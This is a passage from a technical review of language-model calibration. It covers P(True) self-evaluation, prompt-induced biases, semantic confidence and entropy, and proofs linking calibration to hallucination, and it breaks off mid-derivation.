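People wrote the proposals in that test. Judging the model's own answers is harder and more useful. Kadavath and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1 to trivia questions, arithmetic problems, LAMBADA's missing-word passages, GSM8k's school mathematics problems and HumanEval's programming tasks. They then showed the model one of its answers and measured P(True).

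P(True) was poorly calibrated in the zero-shot setting, where the prompt contained six hand-written examples but none from the task being tested. It was typically near 50%, and on arithmetic it was above 50% for almost every answer, right or wrong. Right answers still tended to get higher values than wrong ones. Adding twenty solved examples from the same task to the prompt improved calibration much more than it improved AUROC. The model could already tell many right answers from wrong ones, so the examples mainly taught it what overall level of probability to use.

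Performance also improved when the prompt showed five sampled answers to the question before asking about one of them. The model can then take into account how much the samples agree. Showing samples helped considerably with trivia, arithmetic and LAMBADA, but less with mathematics solutions and programs, which are long and can differ in many ways and still be correct. Combining twenty solved examples with five samples gave the best Brier score on every task.

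P(True) can be used as a filter that keeps only answers scoring above 50%. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the kept answers were far more likely to be right than its answers in general, and the gap between the two accuracies grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues conclude that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them. But the accuracy of the kept answers doesn't show how many right answers the filter removed.

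A model's own answers may be especially hard for it to judge, because it probably assigned a fairly high probability to any wrong answer it produced, whereas a quiz may include wrong options it would never have written. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by having models of each size judge answers from models of every size. Answers from smaller models were always easier to classify, whichever model judged them. Larger models were better judges, even of their own answers.

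Some of the good calibration in this experiment is trivial. The smaller models got nearly all of the mathematics, programming and arithmetic problems wrong, so assigning a P(True) close to zero to every answer was enough to make them calibrated.

### Low calibration error, little information

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also measured P(True) on the recent base models, but for each of the four listed options rather than for answers the models had sampled. Because one option in four is correct, a forecaster who gave every option 25% would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. The table includes this forecaster for comparison.

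| Base model | Accuracy, lettered questions | ECE, lettered questions | ECE of P(True) | Brier score of P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 0.066 | 0.191 | 0.193 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 0.057 | 0.027 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 0.043 | 0.164 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 0.040 | 0.133 | 0.142 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 0.062 | 0.021 | 0.188 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 0.103 | 0.043 | 0.180 |
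| 25% on every option | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0.188 |

The smaller Gemma model's P(True) has the lowest ECE, but its Brier score is no better than that of the forecaster who always answers 25%, so it contains almost no usable information about which option is right. The larger Gemma model's Brier score is only slightly better, although the model chooses the right letter 73% of the time, so its P(True) reflects little of the information it evidently uses to choose answers. Qwen3 30B has a much higher ECE than either Gemma model, but its P(True) is more informative. Only Llama 3.1 70B has both a low ECE and a good Brier score.

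Good calibration on answer letters doesn't reliably carry over to True/False judgements, even when both are single tokens and the questions are the same. It carries over even less to stated confidence. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the same base models for a percentage, the ECE ranged from 0.17 to 0.52. Training on human text doesn't particularly encourage a base model to write accurate percentages, since people rarely write down a calibrated percentage after answering a quiz question.

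### How the prompt shifts the probabilities

A base model's probabilities depend on everything in the prompt, including parts that shouldn't matter. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) studied this in GPT-2 and three sizes of GPT-3, the OpenAI base model released in 2020. In one task, the models labelled film reviews as Positive or Negative after a prompt with four labelled reviews. Changing only the order of those four examples could move the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3's accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%.

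They traced the instability to three biases:

- The model favours labels that occur often in the prompt. On a fact-completion task with four solved examples, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four example answers, when only 24.7% should have.
- It favours labels near the end of the prompt. After three Positive reviews and a final Negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews Negative, although half of them were positive.
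- It favours words that are common in its training text. When sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 equally frequent categories, it chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

Zhao and colleagues measured the combined effect by replacing the review with "N/A", which gives no reason to prefer either label. GPT-3 gave Positive a probability of 61.8% after one prompt with two examples. Their correction divides each label's probability by the probability that label gets for an input like "N/A". In this example, the corrected model would label a review Positive only if the original probability of Positive exceeded 61.8%, rather than 50%. The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points across their tasks and reduced the differences between prompts.

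Zhao and colleagues call the procedure calibration in the sense of zeroing a weighing scale, which they distinguish from statistical calibration. But the biases they found affect statistical calibration too. In one of their examples, the best threshold for separating positive from negative reviews was a 68% probability of Positive, which would have given 94% accuracy. So reviews with a probability between 50% and 68% were mostly negative, and the model was overconfident that they were positive. It ranked the reviews very well, and its error was mostly a uniform shift, much as with P(True) on arithmetic.

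Option letters can introduce bias. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes work by Zheng and colleagues that traced models' preference for certain options in multiple-choice questions to a bias towards particular tokens. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that measured confidence also depends on which tokens researchers count as an answer, even in simple multiple-choice tests.

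The GPT-3 figures are five years old, and recent base models may not be equally sensitive to prompt wording. Llama, Qwen and Gemma have low ECE values with a plain prompt and no examples, so such a prompt is enough to get good calibration when the answer is a letter. But these values were measured with only one wording, so they don't show how much the error would grow with a worse one.

### Chances stated in the prompt

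In all these tests, the probability expresses uncertainty about a definite answer. In another kind of test, the prompt itself determines the right probability. For *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) wrote short texts such as one in which Tommy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles and grabs one of a certain colour. They argue that the model should give "red" a probability of 99/197, or about 50.2%. GPT-4o, a post-trained model, gave it 99.7%.

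Lovering and colleagues tested eight open models in base and chat versions, along with four post-trained OpenAI models. For each of the two colours, they added up the probabilities of variants with and without a capital letter or a leading space. The base models gave the two colours together only 30% to 54% of the probability on average. The researchers consider the split between the colours hard to interpret when so much probability goes to other continuations, so their main calibration results cover only the post-trained models.

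All of those models did poorly. On the marble problems, every model's probabilities were further from the stated chances than those of a rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous colour. Many models were also influenced by details that should be irrelevant. GPT-4o-mini often favoured whichever colour the text mentioned first, and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B favoured the second. Swapping the two colour words could also change a model's behaviour.

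The base models did better when the text described a random draw from a range of whole numbers, such as from 2 up to but not including 5. They put 82% to 96% of their probability on numbers in the range. On average, the most likely number got 28%, close to the 23% it would get from an even split. In the chat versions, it got 66%. So at least on this task, base models spread their probability almost as widely as they should.

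Lovering and colleagues also counted how often the numbers appear in a public collection of three trillion tokens. The base models tended to make larger errors on marble problems whose two numbers differed more in frequency, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.71. This error measure also penalises probability assigned to anything other than the two colours, so it doesn't isolate how the models divide probability between them.

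It is debatable whether any of this counts against the calibration that pretraining produces. Lovering and colleagues describe their standard as a normative assumption about a model's probabilities. Log loss instead rewards a model for matching how real texts continue. Someone writing a story about a bag of marbles isn't drawing at random and may pick the colour that suits the plot, or the one that makes the odds in the story come out as readers expect. A base model could predict such stories perfectly and still fail the marble test. Without a large sample of real texts of this kind, we can't tell how much of the base models' error is bad prediction and how much is accurate prediction of what people write.

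*Express Your Doubts* (2025) makes a related objection to reading output probabilities as confidence. Suppose a model has good reason to be 70% confident in the first of two options. It will be right 70% of the time if it always picks that option, but only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time if it picks each option with probability equal to its confidence. A system built for accuracy should therefore put all its probability on the better option, so its output probabilities would no longer express its confidence.

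This is a good reason not to expect calibrated probabilities on the answer letters from a model trained to give the best answer. It applies less to base models, because log loss penalises putting all the probability on an option that is right only 70% of the time. A user can read the 70% from a base model's output and still choose the top letter, which keeps both the confidence and the accuracy. The marble test has no best answer, and the desired output is the probability distribution itself.

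Newer models still have trouble following stated probabilities. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, asked 12 models with up to 27 billion parameters to generate one random number from a named distribution, such as a Poisson distribution with a given mean. The samples were often far from the requested distribution, but most of the models were post-trained, so this is weak evidence about base models. Fine-tuning on 24 families of distributions reduced the error on 12 unseen families, typically by a factor of two to four, although it made some models worse at arithmetic reasoning. The models could evidently learn to follow stated probabilities, but neither next-token prediction on ordinary text nor the usual post-training rewards had required them to.

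## Does the calibration extend to short answers in the model's own words?

Most questions people ask language models don't come with lettered options, so one answer can again have many wordings. If a model can name the capital of France by writing "Paris" or "It's Paris", calibration on the first token mostly concerns whether people start such an answer with "Paris" or "It", rather than which city is the capital. The model's confidence in Paris is the total probability of every text that gives Paris as the answer, and pretraining doesn't score that total directly.

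### Grouping answers by meaning

In practice, researchers estimate the total by sampling. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the standard method, and *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (Farquhar and colleagues, 2024) developed it. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The researcher samples several answers to the same question, then uses a second model, trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, to compare them in pairs. Two answers go into the same group if each follows from the other, given the question. The test has to run in both directions because "a city in France" follows from "Paris", but not the other way round.

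One of Lamb and colleagues' examples is the question "In a Shakespeare play, Launcelot Gobbo is whose servant?" The correct answer is Shylock. Suppose 50 sampled answers came out as follows.

| Text of the answer | Times sampled | Group |
|---|---|---|
| "Shylock" | 18 | Shylock |
| "Shylock in The Merchant of Venice" | 9 | Shylock |
| "He is Shylock's servant" | 8 | Shylock |
| "Antonio" | 10 | Antonio |
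| "Jessica" | 5 | Jessica |

The most common text makes up only 36% of the 50 answers, but the Shylock group contains 35 of them, so the semantic confidence is 0.7.

Semantic entropy summarises the same groups in a different way. With $P(c)$ as the share of group $c$,

$$H = -\sum_{c} P(c)\ln P(c),$$

which is 0.80 nats for the shares 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Without grouping, the five different texts would give an entropy of 1.52 nats, and much of that would only reflect uncertainty about wording. Semantic entropy also depends on how the less common answers are spread out. If the 15 answers other than Shylock had named 15 different characters, the semantic confidence would still be 0.7, but the semantic entropy would be 1.42 nats.

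Semantic entropy isn't a probability, so one can't compare it directly with a success rate. Researchers have mainly used it to rank answers by reliability. Lamb and colleagues point out that this earlier work largely tested discrimination and left open whether the shares themselves are calibrated.

### Calibration for any grouping

Nakkiran and colleagues, a team at Apple, tackle that question for base models. Their paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They describe the grouping step as a function $B$, which takes a question $x$ and a text $z$ and assigns the text to one of $K$ groups. If the model gives the text $z$ a probability of $p(z \mid x)$, then its probability for group $k$ is

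$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z\,:\,B(x,z)=k} p(z \mid x).$$

Let $k^*$ be the group with the highest probability and $v = \pi_x(k^*)$ that probability, which is the semantic confidence. Let $y$ be the reference answer from the dataset. The model is B-confidence-calibrated on a distribution of questions and reference answers if

$$P\bigl(B(x,y) = k^* \mid v\bigr) = v.$$

Among questions where the model's most likely group of answers has a probability of 70%, the reference answer should belong to that group 70% of the time.

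The definition works for any grouping, even one unrelated to meaning. If every answer is a single letter and $B$ leaves it unchanged, the definition reduces to calibration on multiple-choice questions. For a question about when something happened, $B$ could group the answers by year or by decade. Suppose a model puts 30% on 1905, 25% on 1906, 20% on 1904 and 25% on 1911. Its confidence is 30% if we group by year and 75% if we group by decade. The model can be calibrated under both groupings, because $B$ is also applied to the reference answer, so a coarser grouping raises accuracy as well as confidence. It can also be calibrated under only one of them, and the theory is meant to predict which groupings a model will be calibrated under.

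### What a correction would save

The earlier argument was that a model is calibrated if no simple adjustment would lower its loss. The theory extends this to adjustments that act on whole groups of answers. Each adjustment assigns a number $\tau(v)$ between −1 and 1 to every confidence level $v$. It multiplies the probability of every text in the most likely group by $e^{\tau(v)}$, then rescales all probabilities so that they add up to 1. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly B-confidence-calibrated if and only if no such adjustment lowers its expected log loss. The theorem holds for every model, every grouping and every distribution of questions.

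The reason is the same calculation as in Kalai and colleagues' argument with a single parameter, with $s = e^{\tau}$. The difference is that the set of texts is now the model's most likely meaning for each question, and the factor can vary with the confidence. Let $a$ be 1 if the reference answer is in the most likely group and 0 if it isn't. The adjustment changes the log loss on the question by

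$$\Delta = \log\bigl(1 - v + v e^{\tau}\bigr) - a\tau.$$

The derivative at $\tau = 0$, averaged over all questions with confidence $v$, is the confidence minus the accuracy. If the confidence equals the accuracy, this derivative is zero, and no other value of $\tau$ does better because the expression is convex in $\tau$.

Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of a model that is right on only 60% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%. The best correction has $e^{\tau} = 0.643$, or $\tau \approx -0.44$. After rescaling, every text in the top group has six-sevenths of its old probability, and every other text has four-thirds. On the 60% of questions where the top group is right, the loss rises by $\ln(7/6) = 0.154$ nats. On the other 40%, it falls by $\ln(4/3) = 0.288$ nats. The average saving is therefore

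$$0.4 \times 0.288 - 0.6 \times 0.154 \approx 0.023 \text{ nats per question.}$$

The number of possible wordings makes no difference, because the correction leaves the relative probabilities of the wordings within each group unchanged.

A reduction in loss of 0.023 nats is small. Over a ten-token answer, it comes to about 0.002 nats per token, and only on questions where the confidence is near 70%. As with next-token predictions, the reduction is also roughly proportional to the square of the calibration error, so we should expect pretraining to remove large errors in semantic confidence and leave small ones.

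### Making the correction one token at a time

An image classifier outputs its confidence as a number, so a few extra layers can revise it. A language model doesn't compute its semantic confidence as part of its normal output. To lower its confidence in the answer "Shylock" from 70% to 60%, it has to change its next-token probabilities, starting with the first token, before it has written any of the answer.

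Nakkiran and colleagues work out what the change would have to be. Let $g_i$ be the probability that the finished answer will belong to the top group if token $z_i$ comes next. The adjusted model's probability for $z_i$ is then proportional to

$$p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) \times \bigl[1 + (e^{\tau(v)} - 1)\,g_i\bigr],$$

where $z_{<i}$ stands for the part of the answer already written.

Suppose the model can begin its answer about Launcelot Gobbo with one of three single-token words. If it begins with "He", the sentence has an 80% chance of going on to name Shylock. The total probability of Shylock is 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.7, as before.

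| First word | Original probability | Chance that the answer will be Shylock | Multiplier | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shylock | 0.50 | 1 | 0.643 | 0.429 |
| Antonio | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 |
| He | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.714 | 0.238 |

After "He", the same formula reduces the chance of Shylock from 80% to 72%. The new total is 0.429 + 0.238 × 0.72 = 0.6, the correction's target.

To apply the formula, the model must have its semantic confidence $v$ before it starts writing, and $g_i$ for each possible next token. It doesn't need the right answer, because these quantities describe only its own behaviour. By the theorem, a small circuit can use them to turn the original next-token probabilities into the corrected ones.

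The theory's main prediction is that a base model should be semantically calibrated on questions similar to its training data if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed over the groups. "Easily" means, for instance, that light fine-tuning would be enough. A model seems likely to meet this condition when asked for the capital of France, but not when it solves a mathematics problem in writing, since the final answer depends on steps it hasn't taken yet. Nakkiran and colleagues do find that models are poorly calibrated on such problems. A researcher can check the condition without an answer key, because it involves only the model's own answers.

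### What is proved and what is conjectured

The prediction rests on a chain of three steps, and only one has a full proof.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated on a grouping exactly when no matching adjustment lowers its loss | Proved |
| Pretraining leaves no easily learned adjustment unused | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker claim about idealised training |
| The adjustments are easy to learn if the model can predict its own distribution of answers | Proved only that they are then easy to represent |

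The second step is the same informal assumption that supports next-token calibration. The assumption is stronger here, because correcting the confidence in a meaning requires the model to look ahead to the end of its answer. A small circuit that does this may exist, but gradient descent may not find it, particularly when it would reduce the loss by only a few thousandths of a nat per token.

The prediction also differs from the theorem in two ways. The theorem about token-by-token corrections involves the model's forecasts at every point in the answer, but the prediction involves only the forecast before the first token, which is probably the hardest one to make. The prediction also requires the model to forecast the whole distribution over groups, while the theorem requires only the probability of the top group. Nakkiran and colleagues made these simplifications because they are easier to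 test, and report that they didn't noticeably affect the conclusions.

Even if every step holds, the result covers only the top group. In the Shakespeare example, it would justify reading the 70% for Shylock as a probability of being right, but not the 20% for Antonio. So the result doesn't establish any particular relation between semantic entropy, which uses all the shares, and the error rate.

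### The experiments

Much of the theory is unproved, so most of its support comes from tests on real models. Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The models included more than two dozen base models and many post-trained ones. The questions came from TriviaQA, GSM8K and two harder datasets, OpenMathInstruct-2 and SimpleQA. OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition-level mathematics problems, and SimpleQA contains factual questions that its creators selected to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

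They used up to 10,000 questions from each dataset. Every prompt began with five solved examples, which also set the style of the answer. In the "concise" style, the examples gave only a word, phrase or number. In the "sentence" style, they gave the answer in a complete sentence, and the researchers deliberately varied the structure of these sentences so that the model would phrase its own answers in different ways. (A third style asked for step-by-step reasoning.)

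They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1. For concise answers to mathematics problems, a program extracted the final answer and put it in a standard form. For trivia and for all answers in sentences, a post-trained model, Qwen3-14B, reduced each response to its core answer. On the trivia and factual questions, the same model then judged whether two core answers meant the same thing, so "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" were grouped together. Semantic confidence was the share of answers in the largest group, and the answer counted as right if that group matched the reference answer.

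Some models, especially from the Qwen family, wrote out their reasoning even when the examples contained only short answers. In the test of concise answers to mathematics problems, the researchers discarded any answer longer than about 15 characters. This restricts the test to direct answers, but the confidence on those problems is then measured on a filtered sample of the model's output.

They measured calibration with SmoothECE, a variant of the ECE that blurs the predictions instead of sorting them into bins. They set the width of the blur to 0.05, which makes the values roughly comparable to an ECE with bins of that width.

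Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. On OpenMathInstruct-2, for example, the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors between 0.017 and 0.031. It made little difference whether the models answered in single words or full sentences, even though a sentence can be worded in many more ways. This supports the idea that calibration depends on whether the model can predict the meaning of its answer, not on how many ways the answer can be phrased.

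Size didn't make a clear difference either. Developers rarely publish training details, so Nakkiran and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in for scale. They found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error among base models that answered directly. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were mostly well calibrated. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, was an exception when it answered GSM8K problems in full sentences. It was also poor at predicting its own answers, as we would expect from the theory.

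The results on size differ from those for lettered questions, where Kadavath and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues found that larger models were usually better calibrated. The findings are compatible because they concern different probabilities. A small model that has never learned who employs Launcelot Gobbo can still be semantically calibrated if it names many different characters when asked repeatedly, so that its most common answer makes up a small share of its answers and is seldom right.

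Such calibration can be trivial, as it was for P(True) on problems that the smaller models nearly always got wrong. This probably explains some of the good results for small models on SimpleQA, but it can't explain good calibration where semantic confidence varies a lot between questions.

In these experiments, base models from several developers, trained only to predict text, gave short answers in their own words, and their semantic confidence closely matched how often the answers were right. Calibration on tokens can therefore carry over to free-form answers, contrary to what people sometimes claim. It doesn't guarantee semantic calibration, however, which also depends on the task and on how the developers trained the model.

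### How sampling affects the measured confidence

The usual estimate of semantic confidence is biased. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the share of the most common answer tends to be too high when the same samples are used both to pick that answer and to measure its share. If a model gives two answers with a true probability of 50% each, one of them will usually be ahead by chance in any finite sample. The leading answer's share averages about 62% with 10 samples and 56% with 50.

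The alternative is to choose the answer with one batch of samples and measure its share in a second batch. This removes the upward bias but introduces a downward one, because the first batch sometimes picks an answer that isn't the most likely. Wang and colleagues prove that both estimates converge on the true value as the number of samples grows, and that they barely differ when one answer is much more likely than the others. When two answers are almost equally likely, the second method is more accurate. Their approximation implies that, with 50 samples and only two possible answers, it is more accurate when the answers' probabilities differ by less than about nine percentage points. When the difference is somewhat larger, the second method can give a lower calibration error that is further from the true error.

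Nakkiran and colleagues used the same 50 samples for both purposes, so their confidence values should be a few percentage points too high on closely contested questions. This bias makes a calibrated model look slightly overconfident. It could make a model look calibrated only if the model were actually slightly underconfident on those questions. With 50 samples, the effect is too small to overturn the main result, but studies with five or ten samples need more caution. When Lamb and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the calibration error fell as the number of samples rose from 5 to 25, although most of the improvement came by about 10.

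Sampling temperature also affects how calibrated a model appears. If the model gives two single-token answers 70% and 30%, then at temperature 0.5 it samples the first one 84% of the time. A model that is calibrated at temperature 1 will look overconfident at 0.5, the setting that Kuhn and colleagues used. The theory's prediction applies only at temperature 1, where the samples follow the probabilities that pretraining optimised.

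### Other evidence from 2025 and 2026

Lamb and colleagues report that "base" models have poor semantic calibration at temperature 1 on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, another collection of factual questions. They use "base" to mean that they haven't recalibrated the model. The three models they tested, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, had all gone through instruction tuning, a form of post-training. The theory doesn't predict that such models will be calibrated, and Nakkiran and colleagues found many that weren't, so the two sets of results need not conflict. On SQuAD, where the model answers from a passage in the prompt, Lamb and colleagues' models were well calibrated even before recalibration.

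In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) criticise the original study for being limited to "short, single-hop answers". They are right about the length, but "single-hop" is less accurate, since most GSM8K problems take several steps, though the base models had to answer without writing those steps down. Müller and colleagues tested agreement between sampled answers on scientific questions that called for long explanations, and found that it was well calibrated. However, they left out base models because those models didn't understand the task well enough. Their result extends the use of sampled agreement to other models and longer texts, but it doesn't replicate the finding about base models, which still rests mainly on one study.

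In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that semantic confidence based on the spread of a model's answers to one wording of a question may not reflect its uncertainty about the question itself. For example, "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" have the same answer, but a model may distribute its answers quite differently for the two. Sampling across several paraphrases improved their results. They call this better calibration, but they measure it by AUROC, so the improvement is in discrimination.

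A model can have good semantic calibration even if its confidence changes with the wording of a question. It could give Shylock 60% under one wording and 80% under another, and still be right on 60% of all questions where it has 60% confidence and 80% of those where it has 80%. But the 80% is limited as a guide to that particular question, because a slightly different prompt might have produced 60%.

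### Using the confidence in practice

A single answer doesn't show the model's semantic confidence. A user who asks once sees "Shylock" or "Antonio" and can't tell what the other 49 samples would have been. Measuring the confidence requires running the model many times on the same question and grouping the answers, often with a second model. Nakkiran and colleagues describe their aims as mainly scientific and don't try to reduce this computation.

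The confidence also applies to the most common answer, which isn't always the one the user gets. In the Shakespeare example, a single sample at temperature 1 will be something other than "Shylock" 30% of the time. A system that reported "70% confident" next to a randomly sampled "Antonio" would be misleading, so it would have to return the most common answer to use the calibration properly.

Finally, the evidence comes from four datasets of questions with short, checkable answers, in a format common in pretraining text. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect the choice of dataset to matter much, as long as the questions and prompts resemble that text. They say that TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, doesn't meet this condition and that base models might well be miscalibrated on it. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on a version of TruthfulQA with lettered answer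 options, so it would be worth testing base models on the same questions without the options.

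## Does a model calibrated to its training text state true facts?

Log loss rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. When people often repeat a mistake, a model lowers its loss by repeating it as often as they do. Many true statements appear at most once in the training text. A model can't learn the ones that never appear, but it still has to predict text that states facts of that kind. For both reasons, a model that is well calibrated about text can write many false statements.

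### Popular mistakes

Suppose 80% of the people who write about cracking their knuckles say that it causes arthritis, and the other 20% say that it doesn't. A model that predicts their writing perfectly will give the wrong answer 80% of the time. Fitting the same text more closely doesn't remove such errors, which Lin, Hilton and Evans call "imitative falsehoods" and built the TruthfulQA benchmark to measure.

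A model can copy popular mistakes and still be calibrated about truth. Suppose that answers given by 80% of writers are right 80% of the time. A model that copies these writers gives such answers 80% probability, so it is calibrated about truth on these questions as a whole. But TruthfulQA deliberately collects questions that many people get wrong, so the same model would look badly overconfident on it.

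That fits what Nakkiran and colleagues expect for free answers, but not the good calibration that Kadavath and colleagues found with lettered options. Both could be right, because the options change the kind of text the model is predicting. Someone who writes a quiz with a popular mistake among the options usually knows it is a mistake, so the letter given as the answer is probably correct. A question without options might come from a forum where most people repeat the mistake. Seeing the options may also help the model recognise a true answer it would rarely write by itself.

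One could test this by giving a base model the TruthfulQA questions in three formats: with lettered options, with the same options but an answer in words, and without options. For the last two, one would compare the semantic confidence with the accuracy. If calibration failed only in the third format, that would mean the visible options keep the model calibrated. One could also add solved examples that correct other popular mistakes. If these restored calibration without options, the model must have had the relevant knowledge but been predicting the wrong kind of text.

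Existing measurements of free-form answers don't settle the question. In *LitCab*, Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023) tested several base models on TruthfulQA, and the models answered in full sentences. But they measured confidence by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which depends on how an answer is worded.

Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, tested six post-trained models. With a similar measure of confidence, the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.046 on TriviaQA to 0.386 on TruthfulQA, and GPT-4o's rose from 0.090 to 0.277, while Qwen2.5 7B's fell from 0.310 to 0.187. Abbasli and colleagues attribute failures on TruthfulQA to models confidently asserting falsehoods, but their own figures make this doubtful. The error rate among the answers kept at each confidence cut-off, averaged over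 all cut-offs, was below 1% for the Llama model on TruthfulQA, even with a confidence score that ranked answers worse than chance. This is possible only if almost every answer was graded correct, which would mean the model was underconfident. A model of this size is unlikely to have answered nearly all of these questions correctly, so the grading may be wrong.

### Facts that appear once

Calibrated models would make false statements even if everyone wrote only the truth. Kalai and Vempala (2024) prove this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for "arbitrary facts", which can't be worked out from any rule or pattern. One of their examples is that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. They call a false statement of this kind a hallucination.

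Their setting is deliberately favourable to the model:

- Each training document is an independent draw from the same distribution, and it contains at most one such statement, which is always true.
- Among all the plausible statements one could make, false ones greatly outnumber true ones.
- The training data gives no reason to think that one unseen statement is more likely to be true than another.
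- The model writes without a prompt, so no misleading question can throw it off.

By one definition, a model is calibrated if, for every probability $z$, the statements it produces with probability $z$ have an average probability of $z$ in real text. Like next-token calibration, this requires the model to match text but doesn't require its statements to be true.

The proof uses the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which goes back to Alan Turing. It estimates the probability that the next document contains a fact that isn't in the training data, by dividing the number of facts that appear exactly once by the number of documents. This works because if we remove a random document from the training data, its fact is missing from the remaining documents exactly when it appeared only once. So if 20% of the documents contain a fact that appears nowhere else, about 20%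 of new documents should contain a fact that isn't in the training data.

If about 20% of the statements in real text are absent from the training data, a calibrated model must also devote about 20% of its output to unseen statements. When it gives seen and unseen statements different probabilities, each group's total must match its share of real text. When it gives some seen and unseen statements the same probability, the unseen ones get most of the shared total because there are so many more of them. The model can't distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, and nearly all of them are false, so about 20% of its output will be false.

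The full bound includes corrections for everything that isn't ideal. Let $m$ be the Good–Turing estimate, $n$ the number of documents and $r$ the largest possible ratio of true to false statements. Let $\text{Mis}$ be the model's miscalibration, on a scale from 0 to 1. For any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; m - \text{Mis} - \frac{3r}{\epsilon} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\epsilon)}{n}}.$$

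Suppose there are 10 million documents, 2 million of them contain a fact that appears only once, and there are a million false statements for every true one. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.0020. With 99% probability, a perfectly calibrated model then hallucinates at least 19.8% of the time. If its miscalibration is 0.05, the lower bound falls to 14.8%.

The errors don't have to be about the 2 million facts that appear once, which the model may have memorised. Those facts are used only to estimate how many others are missing.

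Kalai and Vempala also show that calibration alone does not imply a much higher hallucination rate. Their example is a model that repeats a random fact from its training data 80% of the time and otherwise makes up a random unseen statement. It is a terrible language model, but with high probability it is very nearly calibrated, and it hallucinates at most 20% of the time.

The theorem doesn't explain every kind of false statement. Language models have often invented references to books and articles, but a real publication usually appears in several indexes, CVs and web pages. Few of these facts should appear only once in the training text, so the theorem doesn't imply that a calibrated model must make up references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store them all. The theorem doesn't explain arithmetic errors either, because a model can learn the rule and use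 it on numbers it has never seen.

### Generating and recognising true statements

Kalai and colleagues generalise the result in their 2025 paper by linking a model's errors to a simpler task, in which it only has to tell valid text from invalid text. Let $V$ be the set of valid texts and $E$ the set of plausible errors, and assume again that all training text is valid. Their inequality is

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

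- $\text{err}$ is the probability that a text written by the model is an error.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the error rate on a classification task they call "Is-It-Valid". Half the examples come from the training distribution, and half are random errors from $E$. The classifier is the model itself: it accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$.
- $|V|/|E|$ is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
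- $\delta$ is the model's miscalibration at the threshold $1/|E|$, which the rescaling argument gives us reason to expect to be small after pretraining.

The proof is short. As before, let $p$ be the training distribution, $q$ the model's distribution and $A$ the set of texts the classifier accepts. The classifier can reject a valid text or accept an error, so

$$2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = p(\text{not } A) + \frac{|E \cap A|}{|E|}.$$

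Every error in $A$ has probability above $1/|E|$ under the model, so the last term is at most $q(E \cap A)$, the probability that the model writes one of these errors. The other term, $p(\text{not } A)$, is at most $q(\text{not } A) + \delta$. Each valid text outside $A$ has probability at most $1/|E|$, so these texts contribute at most $|V|/|E|$ to $q(\text{not } A)$. The rest of $q(\text{not } A)$ comes from errors outside $A$. The two terms therefore sum to at most $\text{err} + |V|/|E| + \delta$, which proves the inequality.

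A version with prompts covers questions such as "When is this person's birthday?" Suppose the training distribution contains equally many questions about each of 100 people. A model knows 80 of their birthdays and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability for the other 20. Each question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". For the 20 unknown people, every date has a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects every date, and is wrong about the half of the examples that are valid. Its overall error rate is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The model is calibrated at the threshold, so the inequality gives

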